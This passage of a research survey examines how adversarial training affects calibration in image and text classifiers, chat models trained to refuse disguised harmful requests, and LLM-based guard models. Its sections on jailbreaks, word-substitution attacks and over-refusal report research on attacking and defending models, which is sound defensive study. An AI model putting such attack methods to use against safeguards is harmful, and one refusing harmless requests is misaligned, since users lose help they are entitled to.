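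Park and colleagues tested this on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They took correctly classified images and shrank their feature vectors towards zero in 100 equal steps. In almost every combination of network and dataset, the predicted class first changed, on average, after step 98. The lowest average was step 90, for a small transformer on ImageNet. Training with ordinary labels, which set a target of 100% for one class, favours long feature vectors, just as training on separable data favours large weights. Softened labels produced shorter vectors and, in a convolutional network on ImageNet, better calibration.

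A transformer's confidence can thus grow or shrink without changing its answers, so adversarial training could limit that confidence, as it does in the linear case. The effect on calibration would depend partly on how well calibrated the transformer was before. A drop in confidence that corrects an overconfident convolutional network could make a well-calibrated transformer underconfident.

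## Adversarially trained text classifiers built on transformers

BERT and RoBERTa are transformers that read a whole passage at once. Researchers turn them into classifiers by adding an output layer and fine-tuning the network on labelled examples. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested both models on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrases, and choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Both models were well calibrated on test data that resembled the training data. Their calibration was worse on data from other sources, but could still be much better than that of models without pretraining.

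Adversarial training could make such a model underconfident by lowering its confidence, but measurements on DeBERTa, a related transformer, show no such drop. Two adversarial methods left DeBERTa's confidence almost unchanged, and a large rise that seemed to come from another method had a different cause.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but can only keep a word or replace it, such as "dull" with "slow". *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) calculates that if a text has $N$ words and each has $M$ possible synonyms, an attacker can create $(M+1)^N-1$ altered versions. A 20-word review with five synonyms per word has about 3.7 quadrillion.

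Programs that attack text classifiers search by trial and error, and finding one altered text that the model misclassifies can take tens of thousands of runs of that model. Generating new attacks at every training step, as image researchers do, would be far too slow for text. Yoo and Qi instead generated altered texts once per pass through the data, and only for 20% of the examples.

The more common shortcut is to perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first converts its tokens into. Embeddings can change by any amount, so the objective used for images also works here, with the perturbation added to the embeddings instead of to pixel values. PGD training finds the perturbation with the same repeated gradient steps used for images. FreeLB saves computation by using the perturbation from every step to update the model, not only the last.

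A disturbed embedding usually corresponds to no actual word, so a model can become robust to disturbances that no writer could produce. ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination) narrows this mismatch by letting each word move only among mixtures of its synonyms:

$$\tilde{e}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,e(w_{ij}),\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the $j$-th synonym of word $i$, $e(w_{ij})$ is its embedding, and the attack chooses the weights $\alpha_{ij}$.

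### DeBERTa's confidence on film reviews

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review texts labelled positive or negative, with about 8,500 training examples and 1,070 test examples. They report accuracy and mean confidence on unaltered test reviews, from which the other two columns follow (all figures are percentages or percentage points):

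| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Possible range of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 97.08 | 8.12 | 8.1 to 14.0 |
| PGD | 88.24 | 97.56 | 9.32 | 9.3 to 14.2 |
| ASCC | 87.77 | 97.50 | 9.73 | 9.7 to 14.7 |

The last column uses the same two limits on ECE as the earlier comparison of models A and B. The upper limit assumes that the model gives every wrong answer 100% confidence.

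The overconfidence gap grew by 1.2 points with PGD and 1.6 with ASCC, because confidence rose by about half a point and accuracy fell by roughly one. These changes are too small to show that adversarial training harms calibration. The drops in accuracy amount to about 8 and 13 reviews, and accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.7 points. The results are still evidence against a calibration benefit like the one seen with images, since the ordinary model was overconfident by eight points and had plenty of room to improve.

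The averages also imply that mean confidence in wrong answers was at least 74% for the ordinary model, 79% for PGD and 80% for ASCC. The means would be that low only if every right answer had 100% confidence, so these figures don't show which model was most confident in its errors.

On reviews altered by PWWS, an attack that substitutes words, the ordinary model's accuracy was 20.4% and its mean confidence 86.0%. PGD training raised accuracy to 26.7% and confidence to 87.3%, while ASCC training raised them to 23.5% and 87.0%. The gap between confidence and accuracy under attack therefore narrowed by about five points with PGD and two with ASCC, entirely because accuracy rose. Kireev and colleagues' image networks, trained with small disturbances, improved on corrupted photographs in much the same way. By contrast, the 71 robust image networks that Grabinski and colleagues studied were less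 confident in their errors under attack.

The calibration errors in an appendix to the DeBERTa study can't be standard ECEs on these reviews, because the appendix gives 48.8% for the ordinary model, whose ECE can be at most 14.0%. The paper doesn't explain the calculation. One guess is that it used the probability of one fixed class, such as "positive", as the confidence in whichever class the model chose, which would produce values near 50%.

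Raina and colleagues also attacked classifiers for news topics and for emotions in tweets, and repeated some of the film-review tests with RoBERTa and BERT. They report accuracy but not confidence for these experiments, so the evidence on calibration comes from one model and one dataset. They also give no confidence figures for FreeLB.

### Overconfidence from normalised gradients

Another method, DDi-AT (adversarial training with Danskin's descent direction), builds several perturbed versions of each example and combines their gradients into one update. The resulting model had 87.90% accuracy and 99.97% mean confidence, a gap of 12 points. Mean confidence that high is possible only if the model's confidence on wrong answers also averaged above 99%. Taken alone, this result would suggest that adversarial training makes text classifiers much more overconfident.

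The adversarial examples were not the cause. DDi-AT also normalises the gradient, meaning that it rescales every update to the same length before passing it to the optimiser. When Raina and colleagues removed this step, mean confidence fell to 96.98% and the gap to 8.8 points, close to ordinary training. When they added the step to ordinary training, without any adversarial examples, confidence rose to 99.96%. It rose to about the same level when they added it to PGD and ASCC. (The ASCC accuracy is the same with and without normalisation, down to the standard deviation, which may be a copying error. The conclusion holds without that row.)

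Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, shortens gradients above a certain length but leaves the rest unchanged. With clipping, confidence stayed at about 97%. Normalisation also lengthens short gradients, so the lengthening must be what inflates confidence. This is probably because a batch of reviews that the model already classifies correctly has a small gradient, and normalisation gives it as much influence as a batch full of mistakes. Training then keeps enlarging the logits long after the model's answers have stopped changing.

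Most of this extra confidence comes from the scale of the logits. After temperature scaling on held-out reviews, DDi-AT's mean confidence on test reviews was 90.1%, which reduced the gap from 12 points to about 2.

### Overconfidence that looks like robustness

Extreme confidence also made these models look much harder to fool. TextFooler is an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. The table gives each model's accuracy under it, first in an ordinary test and then in one where the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities with a fitted temperature before searching for altered texts:

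| Model | Ordinary test (%) | After rescaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| PGD | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary training, logits enlarged afterwards | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| DDi-AT | 56.5 | 18.4 |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 |

The third row is the clearest case. Enlarging the logits can't change which class comes first, so this model gives every text the same label as the ordinary model does. The same altered reviews fool both models, so the apparent gain of 37 points comes entirely from the attack's failure to find some of them.

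Attacks of this kind test changes to find those that lower the model's confidence in the correct class. If the confidence stays near 100% whatever the attack tries, useful changes look the same as useless ones. Raina and colleagues compared how two attacks ranked the words of each review by their influence on the model, before and after the logits were enlarged. The average rank correlations were only 0.28 and 0.29. In exact arithmetic, a two-class model's ranking should barely change, because the probability still rises with the difference between the two logits. Rounding is probably the cause, since a computer stores probabilities this close to 1 as the same number.

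Extreme underconfidence can also hide a model's weaknesses. Shrinking the logits until every confidence was almost exactly 50% raised accuracy under a character-level attack from 20.1% to 32.2%, but helped little against TextFooler.

A developer who chooses a training method by its accuracy under attack could therefore mistake one of the worst-calibrated models for the safest. PGD with normalised gradients scores highest in the ordinary test above but is 11 points overconfident. Checking accuracy again after rescaling, as the paper recommends, reveals the problem.

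Even real robustness need not go with lower confidence. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature of 200 during training, which pushed the model to spread its logits further apart to compensate. Accuracy under TextFooler, measured after rescaling, rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, more than PGD or ASCC achieved, at a cost of one point of accuracy on unaltered reviews. Unless a user keeps dividing by a suitable temperature, the larger logits mean higher confidence. (The method did not work everywhere: on the full news-topic dataset, it lowered accuracy under attack.)

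### Possible reasons for the difference from images

The DeBERTa experiments don't directly test why confidence fell in image classifiers but not in DeBERTa. The best-supported explanation is that the training perturbations were too weak. As the linear example showed, adversarial training limits confidence only if the attack leaves some training examples on the wrong side of the boundary.

The embedding methods had modest effects. Against the four attacks in the study, PGD training raised DeBERTa's accuracy by two to six points, while ASCC lowered it against TextFooler. Many robust image networks improve much more, from almost no correct answers under attack to a substantial share.

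There is indirect evidence that stronger training would lower confidence. Raina and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps that DDi-AT used to find each disturbance. With three steps, accuracy under PWWS was 61% in the ordinary test and 23% after rescaling. With seven steps, it was 40% and 31%, and with seven steps and five disturbed versions of each example instead of three, it was 32% and 30%. The false part of the robustness had almost disappeared, even though the method still normalised its gradients. Extreme confidence causes the false part, so the stronger attacks probably kept confidence down. But the paper doesn't report confidence for these models, and at some settings the results varied by more than 20 points between runs. A direct test would train models with increasingly large disturbances and measure the overconfidence gap at each size, as Kireev and colleagues did for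 images with ECE.

Pretraining is a second possible explanation. It could give the model features that already separate positive from negative reviews so well that small disturbances rarely make it confuse the two. It could also leave the model so well calibrated that adversarial training has nothing to correct, but this doesn't fit DeBERTa's eight-point gap on the film reviews. Testing the role of pretraining would require adversarially training the same transformer with and without it, which the DeBERTa study did not do.

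Researchers have examined a third difference, the effect on clean accuracy, more closely. Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy on undisturbed inputs, whereas training with small embedding disturbances often improves a text model's accuracy. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), this training raised BERT's accuracy from 84.3% to 85.2% on a sentence-inference task and by 1.2 points on sentiment. It lowered accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0% on HellaSWAG, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The cause of the gains is unclear, and earlier studies that Wu and colleagues cite found similar gains from random disturbances.

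Higher accuracy would reduce overconfidence if confidence stayed the same, so this difference should make calibration better in text than in images. It can't explain the DeBERTa result, where accuracy fell slightly.

Wu and colleagues found a result that may help explain why embedding disturbances sometimes have so little effect. They measured how much the disturbances changed the final prediction and the output of BERT's encoder, the pretrained part of the network. On HellaSWAG, the disturbances raised the training loss more than any other method tested, but they changed the encoder's output no more than random noise did. They were mainly fooling the small classifier on top of the encoder. The researchers then designed disturbances that also shift the encoder's output, and these raised accuracy more consistently across tasks. The accuracy figures don't show whether these new disturbances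 would lower confidence.

Even if all these explanations failed, the DeBERTa result would not show that transformers are the reason, because the text experiments also differ from the image experiments in the type of data, the kind of perturbation and the number of classes. With two classes, for example, confidence in the chosen answer can't fall below 50%, while with CIFAR-10's ten classes it can fall to 10%.

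### Training for calibration directly

Adversarial training perturbs the input but still trains the model towards 100% confidence in the original label. Other methods change the target prediction. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that fine-tuned language models can be severely miscalibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, a less favourable picture than Desai and Durrett's.

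"Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data" describes a method that adds two kinds of artificial example to fine-tuning. The first kind lies between real training examples, and training on these makes the model's predictions change more smoothly from one example to the next. The second kind lies away from the training data, and the model is trained to give all classes equal probability on these. On text classification, the combination gave lower expected calibration error (ECE) than existing calibration methods, and its confidence scores were better at identifying wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. Like adversarial training, the second part uses artificial inputs, but it explicitly trains the model to be uncertain about them.

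Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose to raise uncertainty wherever small changes to a text alter the prediction. They score each input $x$ by

$$\mathrm{SUA}(x)=S(x)-\lambda H(x),$$

where $S(x)$ measures how much the predicted probabilities change, on average, when the text undergoes a small edit or paraphrase. $H(x)$ is the entropy of the prediction, which is zero for a certain answer and highest when all options are equally likely, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. A positive score means that the prediction is less stable than its stated uncertainty would suggest. Their training loss penalises positive scores, along with the instability itself.

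The paper includes ordinary embedding-space adversarial training as a baseline and reports its ECE, which makes it relevant here:

| Task | Standard training | Adversarial training | Temperature scaling | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| Sentence inference | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.056 | 0.041 |
| Topic classification | 0.088 | 0.103 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

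Adversarial training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points on every task and lowered accuracy by about one point. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence rose by about one point at most, similar to the rise for DeBERTa.

The table is at best weak evidence that the DeBERTa result extends to other tasks. Hiremath and Hiremath don't name the models or datasets, and they don't report how much the results vary between runs. In two steps of the main proof, they also replace a quantity with a smaller one while claiming to preserve an upper bound. The proof about calibration error relies on that bound and still contains a drafting remark that begins with "Wait". The table's results need to be replicated with named models and public data.

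### Latent adversarial training of larger models

BERT and DeBERTa are small by current standards, with about 110 million parameters in the versions tested. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) used larger models originally trained to generate text: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Pythia-1.4B, which have 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each a classification layer and trained it on tasks such as judging film reviews and detecting spam.

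Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations in a middle layer instead of the embeddings. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean text plus a weighted loss on the perturbed activations. The technique also serves as a defence against jailbreaks in chat models.

Robustness improved far more than in the DeBERTa experiments. On film reviews, an attack that appends a misleading string of tokens had succeeded on 97% to 99% of attempts against the undefended models. After latent adversarial training, it succeeded on 2% for Llama, 10% for Qwen and 14% for Pythia. Overconfidence could in principle produce some of this improvement by hiding the gradients that the attack follows, but probably not all of it, because the success rate of random strings also fell, from 93% to 0% for Llama and from 98% to 6% for Qwen.

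The main results cover accuracy, attack success and computing cost, but not calibration. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by one to five points, so the models would have become more overconfident unless their confidence fell by at least as much.

It is hard to predict whether adversarial training lowered these classifiers' confidence. Stronger disturbances make a drop more likely, but confidence is limited by the disturbed examples that the model keeps getting wrong, and these classifiers withstand most attacks, so few such examples may be left. The clean part of the loss weakens the limit further. In the invented linear case from the image experiments, giving clean and attacked examples equal weight raises mean confidence on clean inputs from 86% to 93%. The robust image networks still misclassify many attacked pictures, which may partly explain their lower confidence. A text classifier that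 resists nearly every attack could still be overconfident.

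## Chat models and safety filters trained against jailbreaks

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep the right label when someone disturbs the input. A chat model writes free text instead of choosing among fixed labels, so its developers first have to decide what the right response to an attack is, which for safety purposes is nearly always a refusal. The attacks are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by hiding the request in a story or adding a string of odd-looking tokens. Adversarial training of a chat model therefore means raising the probability that it refuses a harmful request even when an attack has disguised it.

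This probability is a kind of confidence about whether to answer, rather than about whether an answer is true. A chat model could learn to refuse every disguised request for a bomb recipe while its confidence about who was the third US president rose, fell or stayed the same.

### Training a model to refuse disguised requests

In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe LATPC, a method they tested on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It is based on the idea that jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look harmless inside the network.

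The method first locates what the network does differently with harmful requests. The researchers run 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the model and record the activations at the last token of each. The average difference between the two groups in layer $l$ is a list of numbers $d_l$, which they call the refusal feature. A mask $m_l$ of ones and zeros keeps the entries that vary least from pair to pair. They then subtract the result from the activations $h_l$ of each harmful training request:

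$$\tilde h_l = h_l-\lambda\,m_l\odot d_l$$

Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack. The formula gives the worst disturbance directly, so no search is needed, unlike in projected gradient descent.

The model then learns to refuse anyway. Training minimises a weighted sum of two log losses:

$$L=-a\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x,\tilde h)\;-\;b\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

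The first term rewards the model for refusing harmful requests while its activations are disturbed. The second, computed on ordinary conversations, preserves the model's usefulness. Neither term compares confidence with accuracy. The second could still shift the model's confidence about facts, as any supervised fine-tuning could, and the direction would depend on the conversations.

Training against jailbreaks is likely to make a model refuse some harmless requests, as an invented one-dimensional example shows. Suppose harmless requests sit at 0 and harmful ones at 4, and the model refuses anything above the midpoint, 2. With $\lambda=0.5$, the attack moves harmful requests to 2, so the boundary has to move to about 1. A harmless request that sounds alarming, such as how to kill a mosquito, might sit at 1.5, so the model would have answered it before but now refuses it.

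### Over-refusal and its correction

Yi and colleagues found that harmless requests that sound harmful clustered with other harmless requests in the network's activations before training, but lay between the harmless and harmful clusters afterward.

LATPC therefore adds a correction when the model is in use. In each layer, a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$ estimates the probability that a request is of the alarming but harmless kind. If the estimate exceeds a threshold $P_0$ close to zero, the method moves the activations by the smallest amount that brings it down to $P_0$:

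$$h'=h+\frac{\operatorname{logit}(P_0)-(w\cdot h+b)}{\|w\|}\cdot\frac{w}{\|w\|},\qquad \operatorname{logit}(P_0)=\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}$$

The researchers call this step "calibration", but it adjusts the boundary between answering and refusing, not the model's confidence in its answers.

The table gives over-refusal on 130 alarming but harmless requests, and the success rate of the Adaptive Attack, which searches for effective prompt templates (all figures are percentages):

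| Model | Over-refusal: original | Trained | Trained and corrected | Attack success: original | Trained | Trained and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 52.3 | 36.2 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 83.1 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 10.7 | 26.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1 | 48.5 | 33.1 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The correction removed much of the new over-refusal, but all three models still refused at least twice as many harmless requests as before training. (The paper's main results list 26.2% for the corrected Llama model, not 36.2%. Both percentages match whole numbers out of 130, so one may be a typing error.) Three other latent-space methods raised Llama's over-refusal to between 29% and 45%, so LATPC isn't unusual.

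Because the correction makes a model refuse less, it would be expected to help attackers, as it did with Mistral. The classifier learned only from harmless requests, some alarming and some not, so it wasn't trained to treat harmful ones differently. Yet with Llama the correction cut attack success from 68% to 14%, and the paper doesn't explain why. This robustness transferred poorly to AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, where the same attack still succeeded against the corrected Llama model 63% of the time, compared with 76% before training.

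Models can over-refuse without adversarial training. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary safety tuning and traced over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. For example, a prompt asking for help with a fake testimonial video includes a harmless request for help with a video. A model that learns to refuse the whole prompt may also refuse the harmless request when it appears alone.

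To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training prompts and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed refused 4% of these cleaned-up prompts. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals mixed with harmless examples, it refused 71%. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to share less with the originals, the tuned model refused 45%, compared with 2% before tuning.

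Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 general harmless training examples with 248 based on the cleaned-up prompts. Refusals of grade-school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, and refusals of an especially difficult set of alarming but harmless requests fell from almost 100% to 59%. The model still refused more often than the untuned version on all five harmless test sets. They counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which may miss politer refusals.

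How likely a model is to refuse a request depends heavily on how closely the request resembles the training prompts. So if a model refuses some type of request 90% of the time, that is little evidence that 90% of those requests are harmful.

### Calibration of guard models

Many developers also use a guard model, a separate language model that labels the chat model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Its probability for "unsafe" has a clear meaning, and researchers can check it against human labels.

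Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, did this for nine guards on 12 datasets. They took token-level confidence in the two labels, rescaled it to sum to one, and computed ECE with 15 bins. Six of the guards can judge prompts as well as responses. Their ECEs, in percent, were:

| Guard | Ordinary prompts, seven sets | Plain harmful prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Ordinary responses | Responses to jailbreaks |
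|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 22.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 24.0 | 20.8 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 50.5 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 21.5 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 59.4 | 54.4 | 19.4 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 6.3 | 34.9 | 18.8 | 13.1 |
| Average | 21.1 | 37.2 | 50.8 | 22.4 | 20.5 |

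The guard models were poorly calibrated on ordinary prompts, with an average calibration error of 21%, and much worse on jailbreaks, at 51%. That gap overstates the effect of the attacks, because the ordinary sets mix safe and harmful prompts while the jailbreaks are disguised harmful requests. The plain harmful prompts, one of the seven ordinary sets, are a fairer comparison because they come from the same benchmark as the jailbreaks. The average error was 14 points higher on the jailbreaks than on those prompts, and nearly all of the increase came from Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The other three guards were already badly calibrated on undisguised harmful requests.

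Some guards also seem to be overconfident and others underconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2 and the permissive Aegis Guard all have an ECE above 50% on jailbreak prompts. Underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE that high, because confidence in the chosen one of two labels is always at least 50%. These three guards must therefore be overconfident on many of the prompts, presumably because they label harmful prompts as safe.

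WildGuard's calibration error, by contrast, appears to come mostly from underconfidence. Its F1 score on the jailbreak prompts, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of its warnings that are right, was 92.8%. That limits its error rate to about 13%. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, so if the reported F1 score and ECE are both correct, at least 21 of the 35 points must come from underconfidence. A guard can therefore catch most attacks and still be poorly calibrated because its confidence is too low.

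Under attack, the six guards were better calibrated on responses than on prompts, with an average ECE of 20% versus 51%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change prompts more than they change responses. Llama Guard's ECE also varied with the chat model that wrote the responses. It was 10.5% for Llama 2 and 49.4% for Solar, but each of these groups had only 33 to 69 responses, and small samples push ECE upward.

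Guard models' safety ratings of responses depend partly on whether the prompt is safe. In one test, researchers replaced every response with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts but 16% after unsafe ones.

### Which corrections helped

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that require no retraining. They fitted temperature scaling on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, many of them harmless but alarming. Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label for an empty input, such as a space. Batch calibration estimates the guard's general leaning from a batch of unlabelled examples instead. The table averages six guards for prompts and all nine for responses (ECE in percent):

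| Correction | Ordinary prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Ordinary responses | Responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 50.8 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5 | 49.1 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5 | 43.9 | 26.4 | 24.6 |
| Batch calibration | 25.7 | 54.2 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

Temperature scaling helped a little everywhere. It can't do much for a guard that is usually wrong, because it never changes the label or lowers confidence below 50%. If a guard labels 20% of jailbreaks correctly, its ECE will be at least 30% at any temperature.

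Contextual calibration divides a guard model's probabilities by those it gives for a single space, then rescales the results to sum to one. This can change the label. Llama Guard 2 gives "safe" a probability of 98.9% for a space, so the correction turns a 95% "safe" into an 83% "unsafe". On jailbreak prompts, it cut Llama Guard 2's expected calibration error (ECE) from 59.6% to 35.0%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where about two thirds of the prompts are safe, it raised the ECE from 13.7% to 39.4%. The correction therefore works best for guards that lean towards "safe" and face mostly harmful prompts, and a developer may not know in advance whether that is the case.

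Temperature scaling works much better when the temperature is fitted on data more similar to the test data. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose chat models as content moderators on seven safety benchmarks, fitting a temperature for each model on half of the items and testing it on the other half. All six models were overconfident, and temperature scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Simple rescaling can thus correct much of their miscalibration on familiar kinds of content. The small gains in the guard study suggest that a temperature chosen on one dataset transfers poorly to others.

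Hu also shows that an average ECE can hide poor performance on either harmless or harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items as harmful, and its ECE was 73% on harmless items but 3% on harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE of the five models in the main ranking, yet missed 54% of harmful content, more than any other. Dedicated guard models were better calibrated than general-purpose models and raised fewer false alarms, although several missed more harmful content outside the categories they were built for.

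Newer guards remain overconfident, and some researchers are changing the training method. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that compares how probable the text is under each label, instead of predicting the label from the text. Across several benchmarks, its average ECE was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, a recent conventional guard. It also passed 88% of harmless prompts that look unsafe, compared with 80% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 77% for WildGuard. In the main comparison, the guards also differ in underlying model and training data, so the new objective may not explain all of the improvement. *ProbGuard* (2026) instead trains a guard to estimate the risk of harm from the first few tokens of a response.

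None of these studies compares the same guard with and without adversarial training. WildGuard had the lowest ECE on jailbreak prompts, and the dataset released with it includes jailbreak-style prompts. But the guards differ in too many other ways for this to be evidence that adversarial training improves calibration.

### The missing measurement on factual questions

No published study appears to have measured chat models' ECE or verbalised confidence on factual questions before and after adversarial training against jailbreaks. Such training includes latent adversarial training and training on continuous attacks, which disturb the prompt's embeddings much as adversarial training of text classifiers does. The same measurements also appear to be missing for circuit breakers, a related defence that trains a model's internal activations away from those that lead to harmful output.

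Yi and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, before and after training it against jailbreaks with several methods. Accuracy was 62.6% for the original model and between 61.2% and 63.1% after latent adversarial training or circuit breakers. These results don't show whether the model's confidence changed, since confidence can change while accuracy stays stable. The researchers scored the test using the probabilities the model gave to the answers, so they could have used the same runs to compute expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.

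A model that refuses too often can still be overconfident when it answers, so over-refusal can't stand in for the missing figures. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' devices. The model refused some harmless inputs, yet its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). The audit compared different models, so it can't show whether safety tuning caused either problem.

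A controlled comparison would start from one chat model and produce several versions of it:

- the original, with no further training;
- one fine-tuned on the ordinary conversations alone;
- one fine-tuned on the conversations and the refusals, with $\lambda=0$, so that nothing disturbs the activations;
- several trained on the same data with increasing values of $\lambda$.

All versions would need the same number of training steps and several random seeds. They would have to be compared with the original model rather than a base model, because the original has usually been through RLHF, which may already have sharpened its probabilities. Researchers would then measure token-level confidence on multiple-choice questions, and sampled-answer and verbalised confidence on questions with short free-text answers. For each type of confidence, they would report accuracy, the overconfidence gap, ECE,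 the Brier score and AUROC, before and after fitting a new temperature. They could add attacked versions of the questions, since Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial inputs can shift the confidence a model states.

Refusals can make calibration figures misleading. One of the models that Xue and colleagues tuned refused 96% of maths problems, and an ECE computed on the remaining 4% would be a poor measure of the model's overall calibration. A model that mainly refuses harder questions could appear better calibrated only because the questions it answers are easier. The fairest comparison would use only questions that every version of the model answers, and would report the refusal rate alongside.

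The most important comparison is between the versions with $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda>0$. If the overconfidence gap shrinks as $\lambda$ grows, the disturbances themselves lower confidence, as they seem to in image classifiers at large radii. If the gap changes just as much at $\lambda=0$, the refusals or the ordinary conversations caused the change, and the version trained on conversations alone would show which.

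## Token probabilities after reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most chat models go through RLHF or a related method before any training against jailbreaks, so their token probabilities may already have shifted. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI observed this effect of RLHF in 2022 and 2023, in two brief experiments that later work still cites.

### Two early measurements

Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied base models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that listed the options by letter. In a quick extra experiment, they tested versions tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and these looked very miscalibrated. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations.

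Since the same temperature worked on all three tasks, RLHF had probably scaled up the logits by a similar factor on each. An earlier test of gender bias fits this explanation, because RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. The researchers warned, however, that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

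OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that post-training raised the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.007 to 0.074 on a subset of MMLU. A change in accuracy probably didn't cause the increase, because the base and post-trained models did equally well on average on a separate set of multiple-choice exams.

An ECE of 0.074 may understate the error in the model's first choices, because OpenAI binned the probabilities of all four options. Suppose a model gives its first choice 90% and the others 3.3% each, and its first choice is right 70% of the time. The ECE for first choices alone is 20 points. Across all four options, a quarter of the probabilities are 20 points too high and the rest are 6.7 points too low on average, so the ECE is 10 points. If GPT-4 was overconfident in the same way, the error on its first choices was about 15 points.

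OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method. The figure's caption doesn't identify the subset of MMLU or give the number of questions, and there is no curve for the tuned model after temperature scaling. Post-training also rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safety tuning from that of the rest of post-training. It also can't show which training stage was responsible or how much the chat format contributed.

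*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports more favourable results. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, 93% of the answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right. For GPT-3.5, only 55% of answers with a similar probability were right. The paper compares two generations of models, so it doesn't show how post-training changed the calibration of either. It does suggest that a capable tuned model can be close to calibrated on some material.

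### How a reward sharpens probabilities

The RLHF objective explains why tuning can make a calibrated model overconfident. Its ideal solution, $\pi^*$, multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant, $Z$. Rewriting the objective for a single prompt shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

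$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls this reweighting exponential tilting. For two answers $a$ and $b$, dividing one probability by the other removes $Z$:

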